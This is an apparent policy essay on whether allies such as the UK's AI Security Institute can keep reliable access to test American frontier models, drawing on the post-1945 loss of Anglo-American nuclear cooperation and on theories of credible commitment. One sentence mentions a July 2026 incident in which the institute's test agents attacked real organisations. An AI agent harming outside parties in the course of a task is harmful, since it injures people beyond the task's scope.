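Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no government would leave the most powerful weapon ever made to a start-up, that companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that decisions about such a weapon should follow a democratic chain of command. He imagined that the companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to a partnership like the one between the Pentagon and its aircraft makers, and he did not expect the government to confiscate the companies. Later that year, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI.

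Haydn Belfield, the Cambridge researcher who wrote *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a national project very unlikely. US law supports that view. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even though the United States was fighting in Korea. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Basu reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was raising money at about $1.4 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost nearly half of what the federal government spends in a year. Researchers could also resign because they dislike military work or would lose large shareholdings.

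The events of 2026 gave some support to each side. Mythos's hacking ability and the June export controls fit Aschenbrenner's prediction that security officials would become involved once models were dangerous enough. The argument about theft is also still strong. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

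On the other hand, the government got much of what it wanted without owning a developer. It delayed a launch and kept new models from British testers by asking, so it has less need to take one over. The cost argument for a state-run project has also weakened, because the largest developers do not yet need public money. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in one round. Governments would have a reason to pay if costs reached the level Belfield estimated for 2030, when a frontier training run might need five gigawatts of power and follow hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, more than almost any company could afford.

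Whether Aschenbrenner is wrong depends on what counts as a government project. By December 2026 there was little sign of state ownership, or even of a merger under state direction, though his deadline has not passed and one serious attack or a Chinese lead could change American politics quickly. A looser version already existed, in which officials influenced who received the strongest models and when. That influence is enough to end a foreign overseer's access, as UK AISI found in September.

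### Secrecy or ownership

A state can own a sensitive project and still let international inspectors see part of it. In 1994 the American government began to let the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor surplus plutonium and enriched uranium at three government-owned sites that had made material or parts for nuclear weapons. But it showed the inspectors only material in forms that revealed nothing about weapon design.

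Private ownership does not guarantee access either. Britain contributed about $2 billion to developing the F-35 fighter, which the American company Lockheed Martin builds. In 2009 a Pentagon official told Reuters that no partner country would receive the source code for the aircraft's software. Britain could buy and fly the aircraft, but could not check for itself how its most important systems worked. A private AI developer under a strict licence could similarly sell allies the use of its models without letting them inspect how the models work.

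Secrecy would directly shut out allied governments, and state ownership would make secrecy easier because officials could classify the developer's work without first needing a contract. Ownership would also stop the developer from speaking independently. Anthropic published objections to the June export controls, which the head of a government laboratory probably would not have done. The EU would also lose much of its legal power, because a government project could choose not to supply anything in Europe.

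A government that runs the project can promise an ally access to all the project's work in a single agreement, whereas today UK AISI has to keep each company and the White House content. But that agreement would replace several sources of access with one, so if the host state broke it, the ally would have no other developer to ask.

The Chinese government has broad authority over its technology companies, yet outsiders can study many leading Chinese models more deeply than leading American ones, because developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights. An overseer can strip out the safeguards, retrain the model and examine its internal activity, but it cannot see unreleased models, most of the training data, or how Chinese agencies use their own versions. If the developers stopped publishing, foreigners would keep the old models, which would soon be out of date. For new ones they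 would depend on commercial services, many of which run on servers in China, where the developer can read every test. Chinese law already allows the government to restrict technology exports, and in 2020 China added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to its control list. Governments that Washington had shut out would suffer most if publication stopped, because they would also lose their alternative to American models.

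### A project shared with allies

Belfield's alternative is a public-private partnership that the United States would lead and its allies would join. The governments would agree on and run a pilot project, increase their investment if it went well, and only then bring in the remaining private efforts. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield expects a joint project to be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by technology companies or by a single country. Allies would have a reason to join because membership would give them access to advanced chips.

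This could be the best position on the scale for a foreign overseer. Allied engineers might see a model while it was still in training, and allied officials might have a vote on whether to continue. But they would also help run the project they were supposed to check. A government that had spent billions on a model and hoped to use it would have reasons to play down a fault. Its staff would have signed secrecy agreements, so even a serious warning might reach only a few ministers.

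Countries outside the partnership could be worse off than they are now. Today an institute in India or Brazil can buy access to most frontier models on the day they go on sale. If the partnership absorbed the private developers and kept its best models for members, that institute would be left with open-weight models and whatever information the members chose to share.

In 2026 the US government showed little sign of wanting a joint project with its allies. It could get their help without sharing its models, as the Pax Silica pact showed, and American developers raised their money from investors. A slower or more expensive race might make allied money and chip equipment more valuable, and a joint project more attractive.

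Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to bring close allies, including Britain, into an inner coalition. He modelled it on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to develop the atomic bomb together.

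## How did Britain lose access to American nuclear research after 1945?

The wartime partnership that Aschenbrenner took as his model lasted about two years. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in writing that it would continue after the war. But American officials stopped sending Britain information after Japan surrendered, and in 1946 Congress made it a crime to share the most important secrets. Britain did not regain access to American weapon designs until 1958.

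### Two promises that few people knew about

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb. By September 1941 Churchill's government had become the first to decide to build one. Brown's chapter *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, which draws on both countries' official histories, describes how Britain lost this lead. Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought their science was ahead. A year later the Americans had the Manhattan Project, their own vast bomb programme, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists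 join them.

Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute with the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943 (text in Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). The two countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about the work without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the collaboration.

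The agreement was weaker on sharing information. Scientists working on the same part of the research would have "full and effective interchange of information and ideas". For the design and operation of large plants, the committee would approve exchanges case by case, if they helped to finish the project as early as possible. Churchill left it to the president to decide Britain's share of any post-war industrial benefits. Britain therefore had a strong claim to the science but a weak one to the engineering knowledge it would need to build a bomb at home.

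The two leaders went further in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's family home in New York State. They initialled an aide-mémoire, a short record of their conversation, agreeing that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Read literally, this meant that neither government could end the collaboration alone.

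According to Brown, Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the aide-mémoire. After he died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy, so the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked for one from the British, who were relying on the American promise it contained. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document that a trusted officer had flown out from London.

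The Quebec Agreement was almost as secret. Neither country's legislature ratified it, and the US Congress did not learn of it until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Clement Attlee, Churchill's wartime deputy, told Parliament that even the War Cabinet knew only that some agreement existed (Hansard, 1954).

### The assurances of November 1945

Attlee became prime minister in July 1945. When the war ended, the Americans told Britain that the flow of information must stop until the two governments had made new arrangements, so he went to Washington that autumn. On 16 November he signed a memorandum with President Harry Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, stating their desire for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". They left the Combined Policy Committee to work out what this cooperation would involve.

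Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, explains why the committee failed. Governments must register their treaties with the United Nations, and the Americans feared that a public pact would disrupt the UN's talks on international control of atomic energy. Britain had also announced plans for large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials doubted that they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack. The British offered to record the arrangement in the committee's minutes instead of signing a new treaty, but the Americans replied that they would have to report that too. The talks broke down on 15 April 1946.

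Attlee cabled Truman the next day that "full and effective" cooperation had to mean at least a full exchange of information. Truman replied on 20 April that nobody had told him the phrase obliged the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant, and that he would not have signed if they had. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs, quotes the reply. Attlee asked King to support the British reading, but King declined, according to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946). The Canadian embassy said only that Canada had given the Americans full information about its own work, and that an American official was permanently stationed at its Chalk River plant.

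### How the McMahon Act closed access

Congress was meanwhile drafting a law to move atomic research from the army to a civilian commission. Senator Brien McMahon's bill was at first "a much freer, less secret" plan, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the history blog Restricted Data. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman asked that the commission be able to carry out international agreements at once, including those on sharing information.

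In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project in Montreal. The news strengthened those in Congress who wanted to keep atomic research secret. They changed the title of one section of the bill from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946.

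The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive, 1946) cut Britain off from American nuclear research. Section 10 banned exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created the category of "restricted data", which still exists. An American who passed such data to Britain to help Britain could go to prison for up to 20 years, while a sentence of death or life imprisonment required an intent to injure the United States. Section 8 let international agreements override the Act, but only if they were treaties approved by the Senate or agreements approved by Congress after the Act passed, so Roosevelt's promises to Britain did not qualify.

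McMahon said publicly in 1952 that nobody had told his committee about the wartime agreements. Churchill, who had become prime minister again in 1951, showed him the Quebec Agreement in Washington in January 1952. When Churchill published the agreement in April 1954, he told the Commons, according to Hansard, that McMahon had replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." McMahon was dead by then, and Churchill was using the remark to blame Attlee's government for losing American help, but McMahon's own public statement is good evidence that the committee had not known.

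It is much less certain that Congress would have spared Britain if it had known. When the administration had to tell members in 1947, two facts were especially awkward. Britain had a right to refuse consent to the use of the American bomb, and it was taking half the uranium from the Belgian Congo while American plants ran short. The administration then set out to renegotiate both arrangements. Congress might have demanded this a year sooner if it had been told earlier.

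Cables from 1946 show that Truman refused to share plant designs with Britain more than three months before he signed the McMahon Act. This contradicts Attlee's statement to the Commons that Truman's administration had been fully prepared to keep its word and that the Senate had prevented it. Roitto (2015), a doctoral thesis, also finds that the Americans seem to have used "atomic diplomacy" against Britain to strengthen their own position. The exclusion therefore began before Congress passed the Act, but the Act made it far harder to end, because from August 1946 a president could no longer reverse it without a new law.

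### What Britain could do about it

Britain could protest, but no court could hear its complaint. In June 1947 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained to the American ambassador that Washington had not kept to the arrangements made at Quebec and Hyde Park. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, Douglas (1947) reported answering that the Act forbade a full exchange. According to a State Department record, British diplomats also asked for whatever the law still allowed, beginning with an exchange of staff.

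Britain could also build its own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted one with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it," and in January 1947 a small group of ministers decided to build it without telling the public or the main economic ministers.

Britain's other asset was uranium. Britain and the United States had split new ore equally since July 1946. Britain had no large reactors yet, so its stocks piled up while the Americans ran short. Attlee had already complained that Washington cooperated on raw materials, which helped the United States, but not on information, which would have helped Britain. In November 1947 the Americans reopened talks, mainly to get the ore.

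The result was the *modus vivendi*, or working arrangement, of 7 January 1948. The United States got all the Congo's ore for two years, and a claim on Britain's stockpile if it needed more. Britain gave up the Quebec Agreement, including its right to consent before the Americans used the bomb. In exchange, the Americans agreed to share information in nine areas, such as health and safety, the detection of distant nuclear explosions, and the design of natural-uranium reactors. The nine areas did not include weapons, and the Act limited everything else. Arneson conceded that the United States shared less than Britain wanted. The work on detecting explosions lasted and became the basis of a close partnership in atomic intelligence.

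### The way back

After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain pressed for complete collaboration. The talks collapsed early in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, who led theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre, confessed to passing secrets from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos to the Soviets. Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer". The US Congress's *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed some restricted data to go abroad, but only after a decision by the president and notice to the congressional atomic energy committee.

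Britain exploded its first bomb in October 1952, but this was not enough to regain access to American research. In April 1954 Churchill told parliament that there was still no agreement on sharing the design or production of atomic weapons. Congress loosened the Act that August, but Britain gained little in practice. Relations reached a post-war low in 1956, when Washington opposed the British and French attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal.

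Britain tested its first hydrogen bombs in May and June 1957, with disappointing yields, and a better one in November. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which convinced many Americans that they were behind in missiles. Within days the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower to propose that the two countries pool their efforts. Eisenhower already thought the Act too restrictive towards allies, and by the end of the month he had promised to seek a change. Congress amended the law, and on 3 July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still exchange weapon designs.

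Britain's bargaining position clearly helped. Under the resulting provisions of the US Code, a president may share certain weapons data only with an ally that makes "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence. To receive bomb designs, the ally must also have made substantial progress on its own weapons, and in 1958 only Britain had. Britain was also hosting American Thor missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from England but not from the United States. When the two countries' weapons scientists compared designs that summer, the Americans called a recess after one British presentation. A British participant recalled that the Americans seemed surprised by how much Britain knew about using fusion fuel to strengthen a fission bomb.

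But Britain had nuclear bombs for five years before it got this agreement, and France, which tested its first bomb in 1960, got nothing comparable. The British hydrogen bomb and Sputnik came in the same year, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The agreement probably depended on Britain having something to trade, the Americans being frightened enough to want it, and Eisenhower being willing to persuade Congress.

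Britain's access remained conditional. NonproArchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) describes a 1987 memo in which British officials warned their defence secretary that the exchange was "very much dependent on a US assessment of UK credibility". The officials recalled that the Americans had withdrawn all but basic technical support between 1963 and 1971, when, by their account, Britain had stopped testing. In 2024 the two governments agreed to extend their cooperation agreement indefinitely.

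### How well the comparison fits AI

UK AISI's access to American models also rests on executive promises that Congress has never approved, and the balance of power has similarly shifted towards the host state. The 1945 cut-off resembles the White House's request of September 2026, since in both cases officials stopped access before any law required it. If Congress later passed an AI secrecy law with a clause like section 8, the memoranda between the British and American institutes could not override it. The memoranda's existence is public, so Congress could not claim, as McMahon did, that nobody had told it, but this would not protect an arrangement that Congress disliked.

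The spy cases are a warning to allies about their own security. Nunn May and Fuchs had worked under wartime arrangements that both governments had approved, but their spying did lasting damage to Britain's case for access. UK AISI's July 2026 accident, in which its test agents attacked real organisations, was far less serious and did not stop its testing of American models. If someone stole model weights through a British tester's account, the damage to Britain's access could be much harder to repair.

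In 1946 Britain asked the United States for much more than a foreign overseer of AI asks for now. It wanted to build nuclear plants and bombs, and Truman resisted giving it engineering help, though he accepted an exchange of basic science. A tester doesn't need the means to build a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so access for oversight ought to be easier to grant. However, test results can also reveal what a government's intelligence agencies are able to do.

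The Quebec Agreement gave Britain the right to refuse consent to the use of the bomb, which was the part of the agreement most like oversight. In December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman came close to promising Attlee that he would ask for consent, but Acheson restrained him. In November 1957 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that no other government could veto American use of nuclear weapons. Britain did not regain its right of refusal in 1958. The Americans readmitted it as a partner in making weapons, with a say over the use of American bases on its own soil, but not as a check on American decisions. An ally that regains access by having something to trade may therefore get technology without oversight.

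The 1946 Act gave the commission ownership of the country's fissile material and bomb plants, so no American company lost foreign sales when Britain lost access. AI developers, by contrast, earn money abroad. Pressure from their customers helped end the export controls of June 2026, although it did not help British testers in September.

A middle power would also struggle to regain access the way Britain did. Britain could build a bomb on its own, though slowly and at great expense, but few countries could build a frontier model. UK AISI's nearest equivalent to the British hydrogen bomb is its skill in finding faults that American testers miss. Like British bomb designs in 1958, this skill is useful to the Americans only if it is good enough to teach them something.

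Even after Eisenhower decided to share nuclear secrets, he told Macmillan in October 1957 that about four uses of atomic energy were too secret to pool unless the Soviets already knew of them. He thought they knew of about two. An American government that applied this rule to AI would let allies examine a secret capability only once Chinese models had it too. By then, testers might be able to study the same capability in an open-weight model without American permission.

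## Why is a promise of future access hard to make binding?

At Hyde Park in 1944, Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that neither government could end their atomic collaboration alone. The United States ended it within two years. By then Truman was president, and the United States had built its bomb and needed British help less. An agreement on access to AI could fail for the same two reasons.

A commitment is a pledge to do or not do something later. It is credible if others have reason to believe it, either because keeping it will still suit the promiser when the time comes or because breaking it will be impossible. Developers let UK AISI test their models voluntarily, as Stan reported, so it has little that counts as a commitment.

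In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, a much larger promise than future access. They suppose that AI might one day let the United States get its way against any rival indefinitely. Rivals who fear this might attack before it happens. Patell and Guest do not discuss allied testers, so applying their reasoning to oversight access goes beyond their paper.

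An ally denied access loses warnings about dangerous models but keeps its independence. It would not go to war over the loss, so it can threaten the host state with much less than a rival could. But the host state also gains far less from excluding an ally's testers than from dominating a rival, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter it.

### When the penalty becomes too small

A government that weighs only costs and benefits keeps a promise on one condition:

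penalty for breaking the promise ≥ gain from exclusion

Patell and Guest derive this condition from a game between two states. One is about to obtain powerful AI and may want to exploit it. The other does not know whether it does, and must decide beforehand whether to attack. If the penalty for exploitation is at least as large as the most an aggressive government could gain, even that government holds back, so the other state does not have to guess its intentions.

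A host state that breaks a promise of access gains whatever it values in keeping foreigners out, such as fewer leaks and better-kept intelligence methods, but loses benefits such as allied cooperation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this loss stays at 10. Today's models can do little that needs hiding, so excluding foreigners is worth only 2. The host state keeps its promise because breaking it would leave it 8 worse off. Some years later, its newest model can break into most networks, and excluding foreigners is worth 50. Breaking the promise would now leave the host state 40 better off.

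The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to deter a broken promise today may be too small once the promiser is much stronger. If the gain from breaking the promise started at 2 and doubled every year, it would be 8 after two years and 16 after three. A penalty between 8 and 16 would therefore stop deterring during the third year, long before the gain reached 50. The same penalty may also come to matter less to the promiser. Patell and Guest point out that if AI brings enormous economic growth, a sum that looks very large now could seem trivial later, and a state that needs others less will care less if they stop cooperating.

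A good record does not solve the problem, because years of access while exclusion was worth 2 would show only that the host state keeps its promises when it has little to gain by breaking them. The penalty needed depends on how far that gain rises. Someone who thinks rivals will always catch up within months, so that secrecy is never worth more than 8, could accept a penalty of 10.

### When the government changes

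The type-shift problem is that the government that must keep a promise may want different things from the one that made it. In game theory, a state's "type" is a hidden characteristic, in this case how much its leaders value excluding other states, and the standard models assume it never changes. Patell and Guest object that voters replace leaders and that leaders change their minds, perhaps most of all when they could gain great power.

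If each year brought a 15 percent chance of a government that would break the promise, the promise would have about a 44 percent chance (0.85^5) of lasting five years and a 20 percent chance of lasting ten. The yearly risk would have to be about 2 percent for the promise to have a 90 percent chance of lasting five years.

The 15 percent is invented, and the calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that no later government restores access. American elections would concentrate the risk in certain years, but policy can also change between elections. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* gives an example from 2025, when the United States required licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China and later reversed the decision. That year the Trump administration also dropped the Biden-era licences for model weights, and with them the exemption for companies in Britain and other close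 allies. Britain lost nothing at the time, but it had no exemption to cite when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) sets out the worry that frequent changes of leader in democracies, though good for accountability, may weaken long-term promises. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) found that democracies tended to keep more consistent policies than other states on alliances, United Nations votes and economic sanctions, even when new leaders with different supporters took office. It attributes this to the way democracies choose leaders and make policy, which limits both the wish and the opportunity to change course. On trade, however, a new leader with different supporters made change more likely in democracies too.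 An export control on AI is a trade measure that a government adopts for security reasons, so it is hard to say which finding applies.

If democratic procedure keeps policy steady, it can protect access only where a government has to follow it. In 2026 a single letter or request was enough to end access. Suppose instead that two bodies had to agree to break the promise, and that each had an independent 15 percent chance of wanting to in any given year. The yearly risk would fall from 15 percent to about 2 percent, and the promise would have an 89 percent chance of lasting five years. The real improvement would be smaller because one party often controls both the White House and Congress, but this lower risk is the main attraction of treaties and statutes.

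A large penalty also helps keep the promise binding after a change of government. If the present government values exclusion at 5 and its successor will value it at 30, a penalty of 10 restrains only the present government, while a penalty of 40 restrains both.

An ally can use the same calculation to decide what a fallback is worth. In Patell and Guest's game, a rival refrains from attacking only if the chance of betrayal is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. An ally's choice is less drastic. It can rely on the promise alone or also pay for a fallback. If the promise has a 15 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 56 percent chance of failing within five years. If tests on open-weight models could recover 3 of the 10 units of value that late access provides, as in the earlier example, the ability to run them would be worth spending up to about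 1.7 units on now (56 percent of 3).

### What a host state could pay to be believed

The economist Thomas Schelling argued during the Cold War that a state could make its commitments believable by making it impossible, or far too costly, to back out. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) compares this with Odysseus tying himself to the mast so he could not steer towards the Sirens. Scholars now use the term "costly signals" for actions whose cost gives others a reason to believe a statement. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds by asking when the signaller incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Patell and Guest adapt all four to promises of restraint, and the examples in the table apply them to access.

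| Signal | When the host state pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | The president publicly promises British testers every new model before release, and would lose face by going back on it |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | The United States pays to build a secure testing laboratory in London |
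| Installment costs | Later | No | It commits itself to the laboratory's running costs for ten years |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the money if it keeps the promise | It deposits money with a neutral third party and gets it back as access continues |

Sunk costs and installment costs do not keep a promise binding after power shifts. If the laboratory cost 30, the United States has spent the 30 whether or not it admits testers, and exclusion is still worth 50. Such spending could at most show good intentions, and Patell and Guest argue that it doesn't show even those, because a government that plans to break its word later also wants to be trusted in the meantime and will pay as readily as an honest one. For example, a host state that needed allied chip equipment for a few more years might consider a laboratory in London a cheap way to get it. Quek adds that a government may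 stop paying installments, so it may need another commitment that makes it keep paying.

Tying hands affects a state's later choice to keep or break its promise, because the penalty applies only if it breaks the promise, but that penalty may be too small. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments punish a breach by refusing later deals, which matters less to a state that no longer needs those deals. Voters might mind a broken promise to Britain more than one to China, but in September 2026 the pressure to restore British testing came mainly from Britain.

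Reducible costs are more promising because the loss is material and does not depend on anyone's outrage. A fixed deposit of 10 still fails when exclusion is worth 50 to the host state, so the deposit would have to grow with that state's economy or its models. Patell and Guest concede that any sum Congress would accept may be too small. Chips on allied soil could also serve as a deposit, though they bring other difficulties.

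Quek tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read about a country that threatened war over territory and had attached a cost to its threat, which Quek set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, only a high cost made the threat more believable than no cost did. With reducible costs, a low cost also did. This suggests that a modest deposit might reassure an ally, though the participants were judging threats rather than promises, and no country in the scenario grew stronger. Such reassurance could be dangerous, since a deposit of 2 might convince British ministers but would not restrain a government that stood to gain 50 by breaking its promise.

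Patell and Guest also describe foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of breaking the promise. Their main example is an AI system that cannot help its owner dominate a rival, or reliably refuses to. For access, the simplest example is giving an ally a copy of the model weights. Once the ally has the weights and enough computers, the host state cannot stop it from testing that model, however much the host would gain by excluding it.

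The guarantee covers only the models the host state has already delivered. Patell and Guest call a similar problem "succession", because a guarantee about one AI system means little if it does not bind the next. In theory, the host state could lock every new model so that it would run only with a key held by the ally. But the host state could also train a model without the lock, so the ally would have to verify that no such model existed. Patell and Guest think this might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States.

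A host state is also least likely to offer the most binding guarantees. Reiter disputes the common view that states tied their hands during the Cold War, arguing that they preferred flexible commitments because a binding one could drag them into the wrong war. A duty to admit testers is far less dangerous than a duty to fight, so his evidence only partly applies here. But officials who fear that the next model will expose an intelligence method have a similar reason to want a commitment they can get out of.

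### Promises that states keep anyway

This argument may be too cynical. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states kept alliance commitments made between 1816 and 1944 about 75 percent of the time when war came. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) put the figure at about two-thirds over two centuries. It found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances of many states, though a few closely related cases account for that lower estimate. Going to war for an ally is a far greater burden than letting its engineers test a model. If states usually keep their promises to fight, a promise of access might hold up better than the invented figures suggest.

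Leeds found that changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy strongly predicted broken promises, which fits both the power-shift and the type-shift problem. Major powers and non-democracies broke their promises more often. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies are no more reliable than other states after accounting for the strategic environment, and that allies are more likely to abandon commitments when that environment is riskier. These findings are relevant to the United States, a major power in an AI race that its officials describe as a matter of national security.

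Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states tend to sign agreements that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, so a high rate of compliance shows little about whether they would keep harder promises. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, a treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent needs a punishment lasting two periods to deter cheating, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

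The United States has for years allowed foreign testing of chatbots shortly before launch. This requires little of the host state, and the alliance figures give some reason to expect it to continue. Allowing tests of a model that American intelligence agencies already use requires far more, and neither set of figures is much evidence of whether the United States would do so.

### Whether a delay would be enough

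A promise can be useful without lasting forever. Patell and Guest note that a rival may need reassurance only until it catches up or gains some other advantage, and an ally may need only time to prepare. If a promise has a 15 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 61 percent chance of lasting three years and a 44 percent chance of lasting five.

An ally could also ask for less, such as six months' notice before access ends. If the gain of 50 built up evenly over five years, six months of continued access would reduce that gain by only 5, and a penalty of 10 would be enough to protect the notice period. But the gain may not build up evenly. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on cyber tasks within four to seven months, so most of the value of hiding a new capability may come in its first six months, when the ally would still have access to it.

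Delay would help an ally a good deal with defence but much less with oversight. In six months, a government could secure hospital networks against attacks that its testers had seen a model carry out. Replacing the lost access would take much longer. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies become dependent if they adopt American or Chinese AI and fall behind if they don't, and proposes that they pool their resources to challenge the leaders. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, warns that such coalitions face serious collective action problems because each member is tempted to let the others pay. Washington might also offer members separate deals to break up the coalition. Even a successful allied model would not restore oversight of American ones.

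### Committing while the race is open

Uncertainty makes promises easier in two ways. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that AI can bring decisive dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it against them, and each doubt reduces the reassurance they need. The host state is uncertain too, so binding itself now is less of a sacrifice than it would be later.

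Suppose American officials see a 20 percent chance that excluding allies will one day be worth 50 to them, and otherwise expect its value to stay at 2. If the penalty for breaking a promise of access is 10, they would break it only in the first case, for a net gain of 40. Agreeing today to raise the penalty to 50 would remove that gain, so they would give up 20 percent of 40, or 8, on average. If the allies wait until officials know that exclusion is worth 50, the same agreement would require them to give up the full 40. An ally that can offer something worth 15 could therefore get the stronger promise now, but not then.

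This works only if the penalty will still hurt when the host state decides whether to keep its word. Uncertainty makes signing easier, but it will be gone by then. An ally that accepts a statement of goodwill in return for its 15 will have used up its leverage and still face a penalty of 10.

The host state has some reason to offer firm terms. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American leverage will last only if the capability gap stays large and allies find the terms of dependence credible enough to stay. But it also expects broad access to models below the frontier and increasingly selective access at the top, with different assurances for different partners. Washington could then make firm promises about the models it has no wish to hide and leave out the most capable ones. Such promises would be of little use to a foreign overseer, even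 if Washington kept them.

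## Would a treaty, a law or a company contract hold?

A written commitment can restrain a government that regrets it by requiring the government to give notice, or get someone else's agreement, before it stops complying. Once the host state gains more from excluding an ally than it loses from any penalty, these requirements may be the ally's only remaining protection. A memorandum, an executive agreement, a treaty and an American statute all commit the host state, with increasing force. A contract commits only the developer. A foreign law that makes market entry conditional on access also applies to the developer, whether or not the host state agrees.

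### Memoranda

During Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. In the text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, they said they intended to advance the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI by developing good methods of measurement, improving their understanding of the most advanced models and exchanging staff. They did not promise access to any model. Either government can leave by written notice, which takes effect on an agreed date or, if there is none, after 180 days.

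The United States suspended the memorandum in December 2025 without needing the 180 days, because the memorandum creates no legal obligations and operates only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. American officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Kirkwood (2026) wrote in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that talks had restarted by February, but that in late October the two sides were still stuck on Britain's digital services tax and its online safety rules. The two testing centres still assessed Kimi K3 together, so their cooperation evidently did not depend on the deal.

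The UK government also has memoranda with the developers. Google DeepMind made the strongest promise. It agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits Anthropic to continue its research collaboration with the institute but does not mention access to models. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, OpenAI's cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

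All three are voluntary and not legally binding. Anthropic's has no end date and no exit procedure, and the company did not breach it by keeping Mythos 5.1 from British testers.

### Executive agreements

An executive agreement is an international agreement that a president makes without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. It can bind the United States in international law, but a later president can end it by giving whatever notice it requires. An agreement made without approval from Congress cannot override a statute, which is why the McMahon Act prevailed over Roosevelt's promises to Britain.

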